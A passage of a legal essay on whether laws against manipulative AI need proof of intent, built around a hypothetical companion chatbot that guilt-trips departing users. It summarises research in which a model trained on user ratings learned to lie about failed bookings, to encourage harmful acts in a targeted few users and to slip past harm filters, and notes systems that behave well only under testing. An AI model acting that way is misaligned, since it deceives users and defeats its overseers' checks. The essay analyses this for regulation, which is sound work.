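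The Court of Justice ruled that giving wrong information to a single consumer could be a misleading practice, even though the error was unintentional and Szabó could have found the right date himself. The authorities also did not have to show separately that the company had fallen short of professional diligence. The rule on misleading practices is therefore stricter than negligence, because even a careful company can break it. The directive also requires that courts or authorities be able to stop an unfair practice without proof of intention or negligence. When setting fines, however, authorities may consider how serious the breach was and what the trader did to repair the damage.

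The developer's ignorance would therefore not protect it in Europe, although the authorities would still have to fit the guilt-inducing goodbye into one of the directive's categories. The goodbye is misleading if it keeps the average consumer in the conversation by deceiving her about what the chatbot is. It is aggressive if it amounts to undue influence, which requires the trader to exploit a position of power over the consumer to pressure her. Her emotional dependence on a companion chatbot might give the trader such a position, but that reading would stretch the provision.

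The list of practices that are always unfair includes explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy if she doesn't buy. A regulator could not apply this rule to the chatbot, which doesn't claim that anyone will lose a job, but the rule shows that European legislators were willing to ban an appeal to pity outright.

### The Texas AI act

Texas has adopted the clearest alternative. The manipulation clause of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person to" physically harm himself, harm someone else or engage in criminal activity (Texas Legislature, *Artificial Intelligence Protection*, 2025, section 552.052).

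Earlier drafts of the clause were quite different. In December 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative, proposed the first in *H.B. No. 1709*. It would have banned AI systems that used subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. He took much of this from the EU's AI Act, which also requires either the objective or the effect. Technology companies complained that the bill was too broad and burdensome, and it never reached a House committee, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025).

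In March 2025 Capriglione tried again with two narrower clauses in *H.B. No. 149*. One banned systems "intentionally developed or deployed" to incite self-harm, violence or crime, and it became section 552.052 with small changes. The other provided that an AI system "shall not intentionally use Deceptive Trade Practices". Oddly, this required the software itself to have the intention, so a court would have had to decide whether a program can intend anything before applying the clause. The legislature left it out of the final act. The omission may matter little to Texans, since the Deceptive Trade Practices Act already covers companies that use chatbots and often requires no intent.

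The guilt-inducing goodbye falls outside the enacted clause for two reasons. The developer didn't aim at guilt or at anything on the list, and staying in a conversation is neither self-harm nor a crime. The second reason would protect even a developer that ordered its engineers to make users feel guilty. If some of the 400 people harmed themselves, that harm would be on the list, but the state would still have to prove that someone intentionally aimed at it. Capriglione's first bill would have come closer to covering the goodbye because it referred to effect, but the developer could have argued that a technique nobody chose was not "purposefully" manipulative.

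Most of the act's other prohibitions on private companies also depend on intent. A company may not build a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone are not enough to prove that intent. The bans on systems that infringe constitutional rights and on systems for producing child sexual abuse images apply only if that was the developer's or deployer's "sole intent". A developer who also had a lawful purpose might therefore escape both bans.

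#### The sponsors' reasons

The sponsors gave general reasons for light regulation but did not argue specifically for the word "intentionally". Capriglione told the International Association of Privacy Professionals, "We didn't want to be overburdensome," and said that legislators had listened to industry (IAPP, *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*). He said that much of the act was written to stop businesses from knowingly deploying AI systems that harm consumers, and that companies acting in good faith should not face large fines for unexpected violations. Privacy Daily's *Texas Senate Passes Responsible AI Governance Measure* (2025) reported that Charles Schwertner, the Senate sponsor, praised the act's "clearly-defined harms" and the flexibility it gives companies to innovate.

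The possible penalties partly support these reasons. The act sets a penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a company cannot cure. Capriglione described an insurer whose AI tool wrongly refuses cover to 5,000 homeowners, and said the insurer could be liable for each refusal. At the minimum penalty for incurable violations, that would be $400 million. If one training error can produce thousands of violations, legislators have reason to reserve such penalties for deliberate wrongs. But the example fits the act poorly, because none of the act's prohibitions covers an honest mistake about a homeowner, and the discrimination clause exempts insurers already subject to rules on unfair discrimination.

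Other parts of the act already protect companies that make honest mistakes. Only the attorney general can sue under it, and must first give the company written notice and 60 days to fix the problem. A company that does so and documents the changes pays nothing. A company also has a defence if it discovers a violation through user feedback or testing, including tests by people trying to make the system misbehave. These provisions suit accidents better than deliberate violations. A company that set out to encourage suicide would get the same 60 days, and it is hard to see how a company could discover its own intent through testing. The act also presumes that defendants used reasonable care, although the manipulation clause doesn't require any. This presumption is probably left over from the first bill, which tied it to specific duties for developers and deployers.

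Both sponsors called the act "outcomes-based", Capriglione in a post quoted in Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill*. The description fits the list of harms in section 552.052 but not the requirement that someone intentionally aimed at them. Anton Dahbura, a Johns Hopkins researcher, used similar language to mean nearly the opposite when he told the Texas Tribune that the law should hold people accountable for harm or illegal acts regardless of the technology they used.

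The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) shows a similar mismatch. It justifies the bill by pointing to AI systems that "may inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias, or make erroneous decisions". According to the analysis, courts must also interpret the act broadly to protect people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks". If a user is injured, a lawyer for the user's state could cite that instruction, but a broad reading can't remove the word "intentionally" from the clause.

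#### How the intent requirement works in practice

The act doesn't define intent, and the trade association NetChoice opposed the bill partly because it found the meaning unclear. Robert Brown, a lawyer at Latham & Watkins, told IAPP that the requirement would limit the act's impact on private companies. But he described it as having disregarded the law's key requirements, which sounds more like recklessness. A Texas court might borrow the definition in the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and infer intention from flagrant disregard of fair practice. If it did, a developer that ignored hundreds of complaints about suicidal users could face more legal risk than the word "intentionally" suggests.

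Ferraro and Saber (2025), two lawyers at Crowell & Moring, expect the act to lead to many investigations and few punishments. They point out in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* that a single unsworn complaint is enough for the attorney general to demand information about a system's purpose, training data, performance metrics and known limitations. In the goodbye example, that information could show that the developer measured success by session length and did not measure how users felt afterwards. The attorney general might then have good evidence of carelessness but no violation of the act to charge, although the same documents could help in a case under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

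Ferraro and Saber advise companies to keep a record of their systems' intended purposes, to protect themselves against accusations of intent. The advice is sensible, but the resulting documents will be written partly with investigators in mind. The act gives individual users no right to sue. Kevin Welch, president of the digital-rights group EFF-Austin, told the Texas Tribune that such laws are effective only if citizens can sue.

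### California's dark-pattern regulation

California has moved in the other direction. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) describes a bill that stops defendants, including developers, from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. The law doesn't specify what state of mind a plaintiff has to prove.

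California's privacy regulations deal with state of mind more directly. Section 7004 governs the screens and menus through which people consent to the use of their data or ask a business to delete it or stop selling it. Agreement obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent. The state's privacy agency has since amended its regulations, most recently effective January 2026, but the 2023 text of section 7004 is still worth studying because it combines several possible substitutes for intent.

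Under the 2023 text, an interface is a dark pattern if it "has the effect of substantially subverting or impairing user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". The business's intent in designing the interface is a factor to consider but isn't decisive. If the business didn't intend this effect but knows of it and doesn't remedy it, the interface "may still be a dark pattern". Deliberate ignorance of the effect may also weigh in favour of finding a dark pattern.

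These sentences don't fit together perfectly. If a substantial effect is enough, as the opening sentence indicates, the agency should not need to consider intent or knowledge. Yet an interface with that effect only "may" be a dark pattern when the business knows about it and does nothing. One way to reconcile them is to treat effect as necessary and the business's state of mind as evidence in doubtful cases. For example, if a menu confuses some people and not others, an internal message in which staff celebrate the confusion could lead the agency to find a dark pattern. The plain words of the opening sentence count against a narrower reading that a business could argue for, in which an effect that nobody intended or knew about is not enough.

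The regulation would not apply to an ordinary goodbye, which has nothing to do with privacy choices. It could apply if a user asked the companion chatbot to delete their conversations and it replied, "So you want to forget me?" In its first draft, published in 2022, the agency criticised wording that makes consumers feel guilt or shame about a choice.

Suppose California applied the same test to farewells. The case against a developer could then grow stronger even if the chatbot kept writing the same lines. At launch, the developer does not intend the lines to make users feel guilty, or know that they do, so the case depends on whether the lines substantially impair users' choices. Three months later, a tester proposes reading a sample of farewells, and a manager refuses because he would rather not know what is in them. This deliberate ignorance counts against the developer. By the sixth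 month, the product team has received complaints, so the developer knows of the effect but has not remedied it.

Under California's privacy statute, as under the FTC Act, state of mind matters to penalties. The statute originally set fines of up to $2,500 for a violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one, and the state's privacy agency adjusts both limits for inflation.

### The attorneys general's letter

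On 9 December 2025 a large bipartisan group of attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states and territories, applied similar reasoning to chatbots. In a letter to companies including Anthropic, Character Technologies, Google, Meta and OpenAI, they objected to "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Attorneys General, 2025). They used "sycophantic" for replies in which a chatbot pursues the user's approval, for example by flattering them or validating their doubts, and "delusional" for replies that are false or likely to mislead, including ones that make the chatbot seem human. They called both kinds of reply dark patterns because such replies subvert or impair people's autonomy.

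The letter also explains how the replies can arise without anyone wanting them. Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate replies and training favours the kind they rate highly. People often prefer agreement to accuracy. The Attorneys General wrote that if a developer gives too much weight to quick signals such as a thumbs-up, the model can become more sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". They cited OpenAI's account of a ChatGPT update that went wrong in this way.

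They did not regard lack of intent as an excuse. In their view, developers must check during training and testing that a model is not producing such replies, and must keep monitoring for harmful ones and correcting them after release. A company that neglects either duty could be liable for using dark patterns. The duty to correct problems after release is close to California's treatment of effects that a company knows about but hasn't fixed, while the duty to test also covers companies that don't yet know of any problem.

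One of the reported incidents closely resembles the goodbye example. According to the letter, chatbots told children that they were real humans who felt abandoned, to get the children to spend more time with them. The developer in the example trained for session length rather than approval, but in both cases training rewards a measure that guilt or flattery happens to improve. On the Attorneys General's view, the developer should have found the lines before launch and removed any that appeared afterwards.

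The letter is weaker on criminal law. The Attorneys General warned that developers might be held accountable when a chatbot encourages someone to commit a crime, and cited state solicitation statutes. One of these, Pennsylvania's, requires an intent to promote or facilitate the crime. A prosecutor would therefore have to find a person with that intent, which is difficult if the encouragement was an accident of training. The civil laws cited in the letter are better suited to such cases because they include duties to warn users of risks and not to sell defective products.

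In the letter, the Attorneys General wrote only that the companies "may" be violating the law, and they relied largely on news reports, complaints and tests by a campaign group. No court has had to accept that a chatbot's flattery is legally a dark pattern. The Attorneys General asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to safeguards including independent audits, recall procedures and a separation between revenue targets and decisions about model safety. That separation would have changed the training reward that produced the goodbye example.

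In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies, partly under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Under that act, the state can ask a court to stop an unfair or deceptive practice without proving intent, but it can collect civil penalties only if the violation was wilful.

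## Judging a system by what it was designed to do

When a law requires intent, or sets a higher penalty for it, investigators usually start with how people built the system. They look for design intent, which is what the people who built or configured the system meant it to do. A court can infer this from an engineer's instructions, what she measured and which results she kept. Because design intent is a human intention, an assessor can look for it without deciding whether programs intend anything.

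### Establishing design intent

An assessor first has to choose whose design counts. One company may train a general model, another may turn it into a companion, and a third may sell the companion under its own brand. If the brand owner writes "don't let people leave easily" in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, the companion may make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. That behaviour is part of the brand owner's design, and the company that trained the model may know nothing about it. The client who ordered the code may also matter more than the person who wrote it.

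The assessor then collects evidence from the specification, the system prompt, the training objective and the success metrics. A specification describes how the system should behave, but companies often write specifications partly for outsiders. A line such as "respect the user's wish to leave" proves little if training rewarded the opposite. The system prompt is better evidence because it directly affects what the model writes. The training objective is the score that training pushes the model to increase, while success metrics are the figures managers use to judge the product. These can differ, for example if a developer trains a model on users' ratings but releases only the versions that lengthen sessions. Session length would then also have shaped the product.

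Many companies run A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on randomly chosen groups of users. How much such a test shows about intent depends on how the versions differed. Suppose the developer in the goodbye example compared its newly trained chatbot with the old one, saw average sessions rise from 20 to 22 minutes, and released the new one. Guilt-inducing replies to a third of goodbyes, each adding six minutes, would account for the whole increase, but the developer knew only that sessions were longer. If it had instead compared a plain farewell with a guilt-inducing one, and kept the guilt-inducing one because it added those six minutes, it would have chosen the guilt itself.

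Internal messages can show why a company made a choice, but they are easy to misread. An engineer who calls a feature "sticky" may only mean that people like it, and a joke about guilt-tripping users may come from someone who never worked on the chatbot's farewell messages. A company that writes little down leaves less evidence than one whose staff discuss their doubts openly.

To infer a purpose from this evidence, the assessor can look for choices that make little sense without that purpose. Rewarding long sessions makes sense for a developer who wants interesting conversations, so it is weak evidence of a plan to manipulate. Keeping the guilt-inducing version after a direct comparison is much harder to explain without such a plan. The assessor then has to compare the purpose with what the system does, because a company may never build what it planned, and a system may do things that nobody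 planned.

### Declared purpose, training objective and manipulative features

"Purpose" has several meanings that an assessor should keep apart. The EU's AI Act defines "intended purpose" as the use for which a provider offers a system, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. This purpose is easy to establish, but the provider writes it. Krook describes a chatbot that gave weight-loss advice to a user with an eating disorder, and points out that therapeutic chatbots that worsen an illness act against their stated objective. Anyone who judged such a chatbot only by its declared purpose would have to call the advice a malfunction, whatever had caused it.

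The objective a system was trained to optimise may differ from its declared purpose. The companion app's declared purpose is friendship, but it was trained to maximise session length. The same behaviour serves both for most of a pleasant conversation, but they conflict when the user wants to go to bed.

A particular feature can also serve to manipulate people even if neither the sales material nor the training objective mentions manipulation. The AI Act prohibits systems that use "purposefully manipulative" techniques, subject to several other conditions, but it does not define the phrase. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (February 2025 text, paragraph 67) interpret the phrase as covering techniques that are designed to change or control what people do at the expense of their autonomy and free choice, or that "objectively aim"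 to do so.

Because of the "or", an assessor can show either that someone designed the technique for this end or that the technique is objectively directed at it. Neither requires anyone to have intended harm. Paragraph 69 goes further and includes systems that manipulate people without any human intending it, for example because manipulation gets high scores when people rate a model's replies during training.

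The act requires that a technique have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. Paragraph 82 of the European Commission's guidelines distinguishes this objective from the intended purpose. A provider that wants to manipulate people will seldom say so in its sales material. The objective may belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself. One example is a chatbot built to flash images too briefly for users to notice, or to exploit users' emotional dependency in advertisements. The guidelines call such techniques "objectively a design feature" aimed at influencing purchases. An assessor could therefore establish the objective by examining what the feature does and how it works, even if its designers never admit to it.

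This is a broad reading of "purposefully", which normally implies that somebody had a purpose. The guidelines also say that the act's prohibitions should be interpreted narrowly, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company could cite that passage to challenge paragraph 69. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

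The guidelines also contain an awkward exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", which does not count as purposefully manipulative if the provider took appropriate precautions against significant harms that were reasonably likely. Precautions are evidence of care, but they don't change what a reply is for. A guilt-inducing farewell keeps people talking in the same way whether or not the provider tested for it. "Incidental" is also vague. The causal condition that Pepp and colleagues propose would make it more definite, because guilt-inducing language would be incidental if the model merely copied it from novels, but not if training reinforced it because it kept people talking.

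### A decoy in the copper market

Prosecutors have already used the design of an algorithm to prove a person's intent. Michael Coscia traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. In 2011 he used two programs he had commissioned. To sell copper futures, a program offered a few contracts slightly above the market price and then placed large orders to buy at rising prices. The large orders made demand seem strong, so the price rose and the small order sold. The program then cancelled the large orders and did the reverse to buy the contracts back more cheaply. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia made $1.4 million in roughly ten weeks.

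Traders call this spoofing. A 2010 US statute defines it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution", so the jury had to decide what Coscia intended. It convicted him, and he received a three-year prison sentence. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), in an opinion by Judge Kenneth Ripple.

Coscia argued that his orders were real, since anyone could have accepted them. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and said that nothing tangible distinguished his supposed intent from theirs. But the design of his programs did. Their programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and be "used to pump [the] market". The programs cancelled large orders after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or once the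 small order had sold completely. They also cancelled large orders that began to fill, which is very hard to explain innocently, because someone who wants to buy copper wants his orders to fill.

*Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, a note on the case by the law firm Davis Polk, quotes the general distinction that lawful traders cancel an order because of something that happens after they place it, while spoofers never intend the order to fill. Coscia had trouble giving another explanation. When regulators asked why only the large orders had such a safeguard, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he said it was common sense because it reduced his risk.

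The trading records matched the design. On one exchange, Coscia traded on only 0.5% of his 24,814 large orders, but about 52% of his small orders filled. According to The Hedge Fund Journal's *Spoofing Conviction Upheld*, 0.57% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. The ruling may not support a conviction based on statistics alone, according to the same article, because the court also relied on other evidence. Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017) reports that, at the oral argument, Ripple described Park's testimony as critical to showing Coscia's intention.

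Prosecutors might not have such evidence against a trader who used machine learning. Suppose he trained a model to maximise profit and it learned to spoof by trial and error. No programmer could testify that the trader had asked for decoy orders, and no line of code would specify when to cancel them. Prosecutors would have the cancellation statistics and the goal of maximising profit, which the trader shares with everyone else in the market.

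### Manipulation that nobody asked for

Something similar can happen when developers train language models to please their users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. The model talked with simulated users, and another language model supplied the ratings those users might give. After each round, the researchers trained the model toward the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, without ever instructing it to deceive or manipulate anyone.

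In one setting, users asked the model to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event tickets, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the model mentioned it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In a therapy setting, users wanted to drink, gamble or hurt someone, and gave better ratings to replies that supported these wishes, so the model learned to encourage them. In two further settings, it learned to play down the dangers of harmful choices and to agree with extreme political views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

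Many real people would dislike a therapist who encouraged their drinking, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of therapy users who rewarded such replies. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from their background information. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else suitable advice. The descriptions of the 2% hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model targeted users even without those hints.

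An assessor at a company that had trained this model might find a specification describing a supportive therapist, and user satisfaction would look like a respectable training objective. A reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Because nobody at the company wanted to manipulate people, its records could be accurate and complete and still contain no sign of such intent.

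Evidence of precautions could also mislead the assessor. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but this made little difference in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. They also used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They gave it a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, or a five-point harm scale. In another version, they trained the model away from the conversations that GPT-4o-mini rejected.

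Filtering often reduced harm, but no version of the filter was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it could stop the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught much of the harmful behaviour, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed. A regulator would normally, and rightly, treat a filter as a sign of good faith, but the finished model may still manipulate people.

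The model's own account of its reasoning can't replace testimony like Park's. When Williams and colleagues had a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and quite often showed that it was willing to deceive or manipulate for that supposed benefit. They caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

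These 2024 results come from simulated users, and the researchers acknowledge that some of those users behaved unrealistically. The researchers saw similar problems in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by current standards. Later evidence comes from real products. OpenAI named training on users' ratings as one cause of the flattering ChatGPT update it withdrew in 2025. The manipulative farewells De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps are weaker evidence, because the audit could not show how the apps had learned them. The OpenAI case supports a link between training on user approval and flattery, but neither case establishes that a model will single out a susceptible 2% of real people.

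### Whether choosing engagement is design intent

A developer that trains a chatbot for longer sessions today can reasonably foresee that it may become manipulative. Williams and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work on the incentive to influence whoever supplies the reward, and experiments that found the same problem in recommender systems. They also expect manipulation to arise regardless of the training method, because they see imperfect feedback as its root cause. A developer that knows this and still trains for engagement has arguably designed a manipulative system.

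The argument for this view is that people who set up a selection process are responsible for what it selects. Coscia didn't personally decide to place each of his more than 450,000 large orders, but he was still responsible for them. Similarly, a manager who pays debt collectors only for the money they recover, and never asks how they recover it, is responsible for at least some of their threats. If design intent required an explicit request, companies could benefit from manipulation without being held responsible, by choosing a metric that rewards it and letting training produce it.

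However, engagement also increases when a chatbot is funny, kind or useful, so choosing it as an objective doesn't single out manipulation, just as choosing profit doesn't single out spoofing. Taking a known risk is ordinarily recklessness rather than purpose. If courts treated the two alike, they would blame a developer that hoped training would produce better jokes as much as one that ordered guilt trips. Williams and colleagues think any form of feedback, including ratings from paid reviewers, is at least somewhat imperfect and open to gaming. If they are right, treating a known risk as intent would mean that nearly every company that trains chatbots on human feedback intends manipulation.

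This last objection seems decisive against treating the choice of engagement as design intent by itself. But if the developer reads the farewells, sees that guilt lengthens sessions and releases the model anyway, it has chosen the guilt almost as clearly as if it had kept the winning version in an A/B test. Similarly, the manager makes a choice by continuing to pay the same commission after hearing about the threats. What designers knowingly keep is part of the design, although it may be difficult to prove that they knew.

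### Applying the test to the goodbye example

The developer of the companion chatbot both trained the model and runs the app, so the developer's design is the one that counts. Suppose the specification describes a warm companion, the system prompt doesn't mention farewells, and no internal message mentions guilt. The training objective was session length, and the developer compared only whole versions of the chatbot.

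This evidence shows that the developer intended to keep people talking, but not that it intended to do so through guilt, because the same evidence would exist if it had hoped for livelier conversation. A rule that required design intent to manipulate would therefore not cover the farewells, despite the serious harm to 400 people. The European Commission's reading of "purposefully manipulative" probably would, since the replies objectively serve to keep people from leaving. The developer would struggle to call them incidental when training reinforced them for that effect. A regulator would still have to establish the act's other conditions.

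The result could change if one more document showed that a product manager had read a sample of farewells, noticed the extra six minutes and rejected a proposal to remove the guilt. The developer would then have adopted the guilt as part of the design.

Other documents could make the developer look guiltier than it is. For example, an engineer might propose guilt-inducing farewells and her manager might refuse, but the model might later learn them anyway because it was trained to make sessions longer. A prosecutor would want to show a jury her proposal because it matches the chatbot's behaviour exactly. But the proposal didn't cause the behaviour, and the manager's refusal is evidence that the company did not want it.

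## Judging a system by its foreseeable effects

A company can release a chatbot that predictably hurts people without leaving any record of wanting to manipulate anyone. Regulators and judges can assess such cases by foreseeable effects, meaning results that a reasonable developer or deployer would have expected as a real possibility. The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation includes a test of this kind, with some awkward qualifications. Judges have long applied similar tests to careless conduct and badly designed products.

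### The European ban on harmful manipulation

The ban in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's guidelines, published the same month, split the ban into four conditions (paragraph 60), and a regulator has to establish all of them.

The ban covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it, so it applies to both developers and deployers. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Those techniques must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, a phrase that means much the same here as in EU consumer law. The distorted behaviour must also cause someone significant harm, or be reasonably likely to.

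A causal link must also connect the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The European Commission asks only for a plausible link, but *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, counts the link as a fifth condition. In the goodbye example, this condition could be the hardest to satisfy. Session data can show that guilt keeps users talking, but not that staying harmed them. Someone who has a breakdown after months of late-night conversations may have been heading for one before she installed the app.

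A user who says goodnight every evening and stays six minutes longer each time out of guilt loses more than 36 hours a year. The guidelines require a substantial impact on behaviour for a distortion to be material, and six minutes may seem too trivial to qualify if only one evening is considered.

### How "or the effect" entered the text

The European Union's bans on manipulative AI originally depended on a system's purpose. *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2023) describes the two bans in the European Commission's 2021 proposal, one on subliminal techniques and the other on systems that exploit a group's vulnerability due to age or disability. Both applied only to systems that did these things in order to distort behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm.

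Cohen thought the proposal targeted the wrong techniques. She was less worried about images that flash by unnoticed than about AI's growing ability to find and exploit the weaknesses of particular people. A rule that treats only certain groups as vulnerable would not address that ability.

The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, changed the purpose test in December 2022 to "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour. The European Parliament adopted the same alternative in June 2023. It also added manipulative and deceptive techniques, which partly addresses Cohen's criticism, but put the word "purposefully" in front of them. The final wording therefore combines a word about purpose with a test of effects, and most disputes about the ban come from that combination.

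### Manipulation that no human intended

In the guidelines, the European Commission gives effects more weight than intent. Paragraph 69 covers systems that learn to manipulate people without any human intending it, and paragraph 73 covers systems that learn to deceive because deception improves their performance. An example of the latter is a system that recognises a test, behaves well until it ends, and then resumes its earlier behaviour.

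Under paragraphs 76 and 83, an intention to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary. Because all four conditions of the ban must hold, this can only mean that intention is sufficient for the condition about distortion. A developer that tried to manipulate people in a way that was never likely to cause anyone significant harm would therefore not break the ban.

A regulator also doesn't have to wait for the distortion to happen. Under paragraph 84, a system only has to be capable of impairing people's decisions, judged on all the circumstances, the available science and what is known about the system's impact in real life. The guidelines' most useful example, in the same paragraph, is a well-being chatbot whose provider wants to help people live healthily. The chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If the provider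 could reasonably expect certain users to follow this advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, the ban applies, even though the provider intended neither the advice nor the harm.

However, the European Commission bases its conclusion on both the system's capability and the provider's failure to take appropriate measures to prevent the harmful effects. A provider with good safeguards might therefore avoid the ban even if a few users still hurt themselves, which makes the effect test more like negligence than strict liability.

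The exclusion for "merely incidental" manipulation also depends on precautions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the guidelines suggest measures such as giving users appropriate controls, complying with other relevant laws and following industry standards. The developer in the goodbye example took no precautions over farewells, so the exclusion would not help it even if the guilt were incidental. A developer that had installed a filter would have a better case, but Williams and colleagues found that models can learn harmful behaviour despite filters. The exclusion would be too generous if a precaution counted as "appropriate" just because it looked sensible when the developer chose it, so a regulator should also ask whether the developer checked that it worked.

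Another exclusion covers hallucinations, the false statements that generative models produce without their developers intending it. Under paragraph 73, a system that hallucinates may not count as deceptive, particularly if the provider has told users about its limitations and built in safeguards to minimise errors. The system must also be neither intended for nor deployed in sensitive contexts such as health, education or elections, where serious harm is likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary mentions only the disclosure to users, which could lead a company to think that a disclaimer is enough.

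The exclusion makes sense for random errors. If a chatbot gets the date of a battle wrong, its developer gains nothing. The line "I'll just sit here by myself, then" is a different kind of falsehood, because training reinforced it for keeping people in the conversation. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would not warn users that it may say false things that keep them talking.

### Objections to the effect test

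A company's best textual argument is that "or the effect" applies only to the distortion of behaviour, so the technique must still be purposefully manipulative, whatever its effect. The European Commission cannot easily argue that this reading makes the words pointless, because they would still cover a developer that deliberately used a mild trick and distorted people's behaviour far more than it had planned.

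A regulator has two replies. The first is Recital 29, part of the act's explanatory preamble, which states that neither the provider nor the deployer need intend significant harm. That helps a little, although intending harm is different from intending to manipulate. The more promising reply is to call the technique deceptive. The guidelines list deceptive techniques separately from purposefully manipulative ones, and define deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people. If "purposefully" does not apply to "deceptive", a regulator could proceed against the goodbyes because they imply that the program will be lonely. The developer would answer, as it would in the United States, that adults know the program will not be lonely.

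The European Commission's call for narrow interpretation in paragraph 57 of its guidelines is a further difficulty, but paragraph 93 supports a broader reading. There, the Commission reasons that because the act aims for a high level of protection, regulators should consider indirect and systemic harms as well as immediate ones. A court could cite either paragraph, but the guidelines don't bind it.

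Slow, cumulative harm is the most practical problem, though the guidelines cover it on paper. Paragraph 84 makes the timing of harm irrelevant for addiction-like behaviour as long as the harm is reasonably likely. Paragraph 92 lists cumulative effects, duration and the vulnerability of the people affected among the factors that make harm significant. Paragraph 88 gives an example close to the goodbye one, a companionship app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent on it, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour.

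Harm can be hard to prove because no single conversation does serious damage, and by the time someone is ill, several versions of the model may have talked to her. Lonely people are also more likely to use companion apps, so unhappiness among heavy users does not show that the app caused it. Averages can hide harm too. Under the guidelines, regulators normally consider an average member of the affected group, but paragraph 81 lets them examine specific individuals where manipulation is personalised. They would need that option for a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which manipulated 2% of its users and treated everyone else well.

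Nobody has yet tested these arguments in a reported case. digitalGOV's *The European Commission has published an annual report* (2026), a Portuguese government summary, notes that the European Commission's review found no reported breaches of Article 5 and that the Commission will monitor emotional-support chatbots. The lack of reported breaches is weak evidence that companies comply, because by June 2026 only eight member states had designated the authorities that enforce the bans, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026).

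### The bans that apply from December 2026

Legislators have since written a clearer version of the effect test for a different harm. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds two bans to Article 5. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. Both apply from 2 December 2026. Latvijas Banka's *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the guidelines of February 2025 do not cover them.

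These bans set different tests for providers and deployers. A provider may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to generate such material. Even without that purpose, the provider may not market the system if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its design, training or features, obtainable without significant technical modification, and the system also lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material.

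The preamble to the European Union's omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains what makes safeguards such as refusal training and output filters adequate. They must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must account for users who try to bypass them. The ban on use does not cover accidental generation.

Adding "reproducible" is useful because it keeps a provider from facing the act's highest fines over an output that nobody can obtain again. The guilt-inducing goodbyes would easily pass such a test. A tester could get the chatbot to produce them within minutes, and the developer had no safeguard against them.

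The new wording could affect how courts read the older ban on manipulation, though it is hard to predict in which direction. A regulator could argue that legislators have endorsed the approach the European Commission already took to the well-being chatbot, which combined foreseeable effects with missing safeguards. A company could respond that legislators evidently know how to write such a test and chose not to include one in the manipulation ban.

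### What reasonable care would have cost

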